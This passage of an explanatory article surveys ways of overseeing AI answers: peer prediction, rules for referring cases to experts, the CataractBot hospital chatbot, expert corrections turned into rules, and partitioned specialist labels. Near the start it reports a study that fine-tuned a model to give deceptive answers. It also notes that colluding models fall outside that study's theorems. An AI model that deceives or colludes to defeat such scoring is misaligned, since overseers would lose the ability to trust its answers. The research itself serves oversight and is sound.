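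*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to score language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert although it may be very weak, then estimates how likely one model's answer is with and without seeing another's. An answer scores well if seeing it makes the others easier to predict.

In one training experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model of eight billion parameters on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. They used an expert model about sixty times smaller and no gold labels. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a judge model of seven billion parameters which answers were good.

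The result is impressive, but the training mostly restored knowledge the model already had. The same training had little effect on models not trained to deceive. Three of the four models answering the questions were also honest copies of the same model, so a mistake they all made would have earned a good score. The theorems cover a model that deceives alone, but not groups that collude.

Peer prediction schemes are usually designed so that honest reporting earns the highest score on average, but a rater who gets a bonus only above a certain score cares about her chance of reaching it, not her average. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, observe that no existing scheme covers such cases without strong assumptions, and propose one that does for yes-or-no reports.

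### Deciding who should judge what

Many of these problems disappear if a developer asks each person only about things they can judge. The woman can say whether the chatbot's reply was clear and whether it listed her medicines correctly. Software or a model can check whether the dose matches the leaflet the chatbot quoted. A pharmacist has to decide whether that dose is right for her kidneys.

Experts can't review everything, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing cases. A simple rule is to refer an answer when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm a mistake would do, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs £5 and reliably catches mistakes. If a dose has a 2% chance of being wrong and a mistake would do £2,000 of harm on average, the review is worth £40. If a recipe has a 20% chance of being wrong but a mistake would do only £2 of harm, the review is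 worth 40p. Under this rule the developer would refer the dose and not the recipe, whereas a system that referred only the least certain answers would choose the recipe.

Estimating the chance of a mistake is harder. Disagreement is a common guide, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses two measures of it to rank outputs by risk. The first is how evenly the judges' votes are split, and the second is how uncertain the Dawid-Skene method is after weighting those votes. But the paper acknowledges that the method can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, and then the output looks safe.

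In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. A perfect expert who reviewed the other 681 items would have corrected about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but the 29 or so unanimous mistakes would have gone unreviewed. Kohli also mentions Trust-or-Escalate, a 2025 framework that uses one model's confidence to decide whether a human reviews a case.

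A model can also serve as a first check on users. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared human preference labels in a widely used dataset with the choices of eight reward models. For about 26% of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the person. The researchers then had three people re-examine a sample. Among the labels that both these people and all eight models rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. Such disagreement is a sensible reason to refer a case to an expert, but agreement is weaker evidence, because reward models learn from human preferences and may also favor fluent wrong answers.

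Whatever rule a developer uses to refer cases to experts, the developer should also send them a small random sample of the cases the rule would skip. Only this sample can show how often users and models are both wrong about the same case.

### Expert corrections in a hospital chatbot

CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people having cataract surgery at an eye hospital in Bangalore, refers almost every substantive answer to a person (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). Patients and the relatives or friends accompanying them can type or speak in five languages, and GPT-4 replies from documents the hospital's staff have chosen.

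1. The user receives an answer within seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has verified it.
2. Medical answers go to the patient's surgeon, and answers about matters such as scheduling or insurance go to a patient coordinator. The system asks whether the answer is accurate and complete.
3. If the expert taps "Yes", the question mark becomes a green tick. If she taps "No", it becomes a red cross, and she types a rough correction. GPT-4 merges this with the original answer and sends the result to the user.
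4. If nobody has responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second expert. Reminders follow after six.
5. Each evening, a senior surgeon receives the day's corrections, decides which would help other patients and edits them. At 3 a.m. the system adds these to its documents, and it gives them priority when answering later questions.

The hospital's staff preferred to show unverified answers immediately, because patients who had to wait might phone repeatedly or search online. But patients may then act on a wrong answer before the red cross marking it as incorrect arrives.

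Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, followed 318 users for 24 weeks. Verification took 160 minutes on average. Experts marked 65.6% of the chatbot's answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Most of their corrections added information, and nearly half of the answers they rejected were "I don't know" responses.

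The improvement was probably real, since the chatbot had more to draw on, but the study had no comparison group and measured improvement by the experts' own verdicts. Experts could approve an answer with one tap but had to write a correction to reject it, so busy surgeons had some reason to approve answers that were merely good enough, and to do so more often as the weeks passed.

Experts also gave less attention to questions whose answers would not help anyone else. They left 25% of logistical questions unanswered, compared with 1% of medical ones. Many logistical questions came in a rush the day before surgery. Answers about one patient's schedule also could not go into the shared documents, so they did not reduce the experts' future work. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest connecting the chatbot to the hospital's records. The woman with weak kidneys would face the same problem, because the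 right dose depends on her own blood test.

The experts also disagreed at times. One surgeon approved the advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the documents, and the chatbot began answering "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10–14 days". Individual surgeons kept correcting these answers to match their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues propose separate sections for each doctor's preferences, which would stop the contradictions but wouldn't show which advice was better for the patient.

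### Turning corrections into rules

CataractBot reuses a correction when a later question is similar. A correction turned into a rule can cover many more questions. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. Some questions ask for facts that the table implies but doesn't state, such as which type of drug a trial used. When an expert corrects such an answer, the system writes a short program to derive the right value, tests it and stores it for later questions.

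The researchers supplied corrections for 299 questions, and the system used them to write 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the average score for the derived values, which penalizes both wrong and missing values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. In another test, the researchers drew corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had generalized beyond the corrected answers.

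A bad rule affects just as many answers as a good one. On 17 questions about one group of cancer drugs, the system reused a program it had learned for a related kind of question, and its score fell from 100% to 5.9%. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each rule before use.

All the corrections were simulated from the reference answers, so they were always right and never contradicted each other. Real experts would make mistakes, disagree as the surgeons did, and sometimes rely on information the system cannot see, as clinicians did when they edited AI-drafted notes. The seven-point gain is therefore best read as what good corrections could achieve.

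Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, try to reuse the reasoning behind experts' verdicts. In interviews, senior experts judge examples of AI output and explain their reasons, which a small team turns into written standards. Other experts apply the standards to a set of outputs to produce gold labels. If they disagree about a label, a senior expert decides or, when the disagreement seems reasonable, a larger group votes. The developers then adjust an LLM judge until it reproduces the labels as closely as it can. The researchers work for or with Forum AI, which builds such evaluation systems.

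They tested this on AI answers about the news. Two experts using the standards agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 and 0.69 for source quality and 0.72 for neutrality. The automated judge matched the experts' consensus with F1 scores (which balance false alarms against misses) of 0.81 and 0.97 for source quality and 0.86 for neutrality. Alpha and F1 are different scales, so these figures don't show whether the judge is as good as another expert. Models without the calibration did much worse on source quality. A judge like this would let a developer check far more answers than the experts could read, but it would also repeat any mistake in the experts' standards across all of those answers.

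### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can judge the whole answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is in her field. If she says yes, the developer learns the right answer, as with an ordinary label. If she says no, the developer learns that the answer in her field is wrong.

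Consider only the questions where the specialist said no. Let A be the system's accuracy and q the share of these questions on which it avoided the answer she ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, its answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones that the specialist could have ruled out, so she catches it with probability 1/(K − 1). That gives 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), or

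A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If there are four possible answers and specialists rule out the system's answer 10% of the time, q is 0.9 and the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The formula needs at least three possible answers.

The estimate is right on average but noisy. To match the precision of a given number of ordinary labels, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many negative labels. That is about four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 fields (K = 16) and a system that is right 20% of the time (A = 0.2). On a medical exam, 300 negative labels per run gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, negative labels gave an estimate of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues get steadier estimates by combining both kinds of label and giving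 more weight to the less noisy kind.

They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to a model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But the researchers tried both the corrected estimate and the raw q and reported whichever worked better.

The researchers generated the negative labels from answer keys, without specialists, so every "not my field" was true. In practice, a cardiologist will sometimes fail to recognise an unusual heart problem. If specialists covering four fields missed 10% of the cases in their own fields, a system that was always right would appear to be right only about 90% of the time. Most cardiologists might also overlook the same rare condition.

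Lay users can also sometimes rule out answers, for instance when one assumes something false about them. The formula wouldn't apply to their objections, because they notice only some kinds of error and nobody chose their questions at random. A developer could still use the objections to decide which replies an expert should see first.
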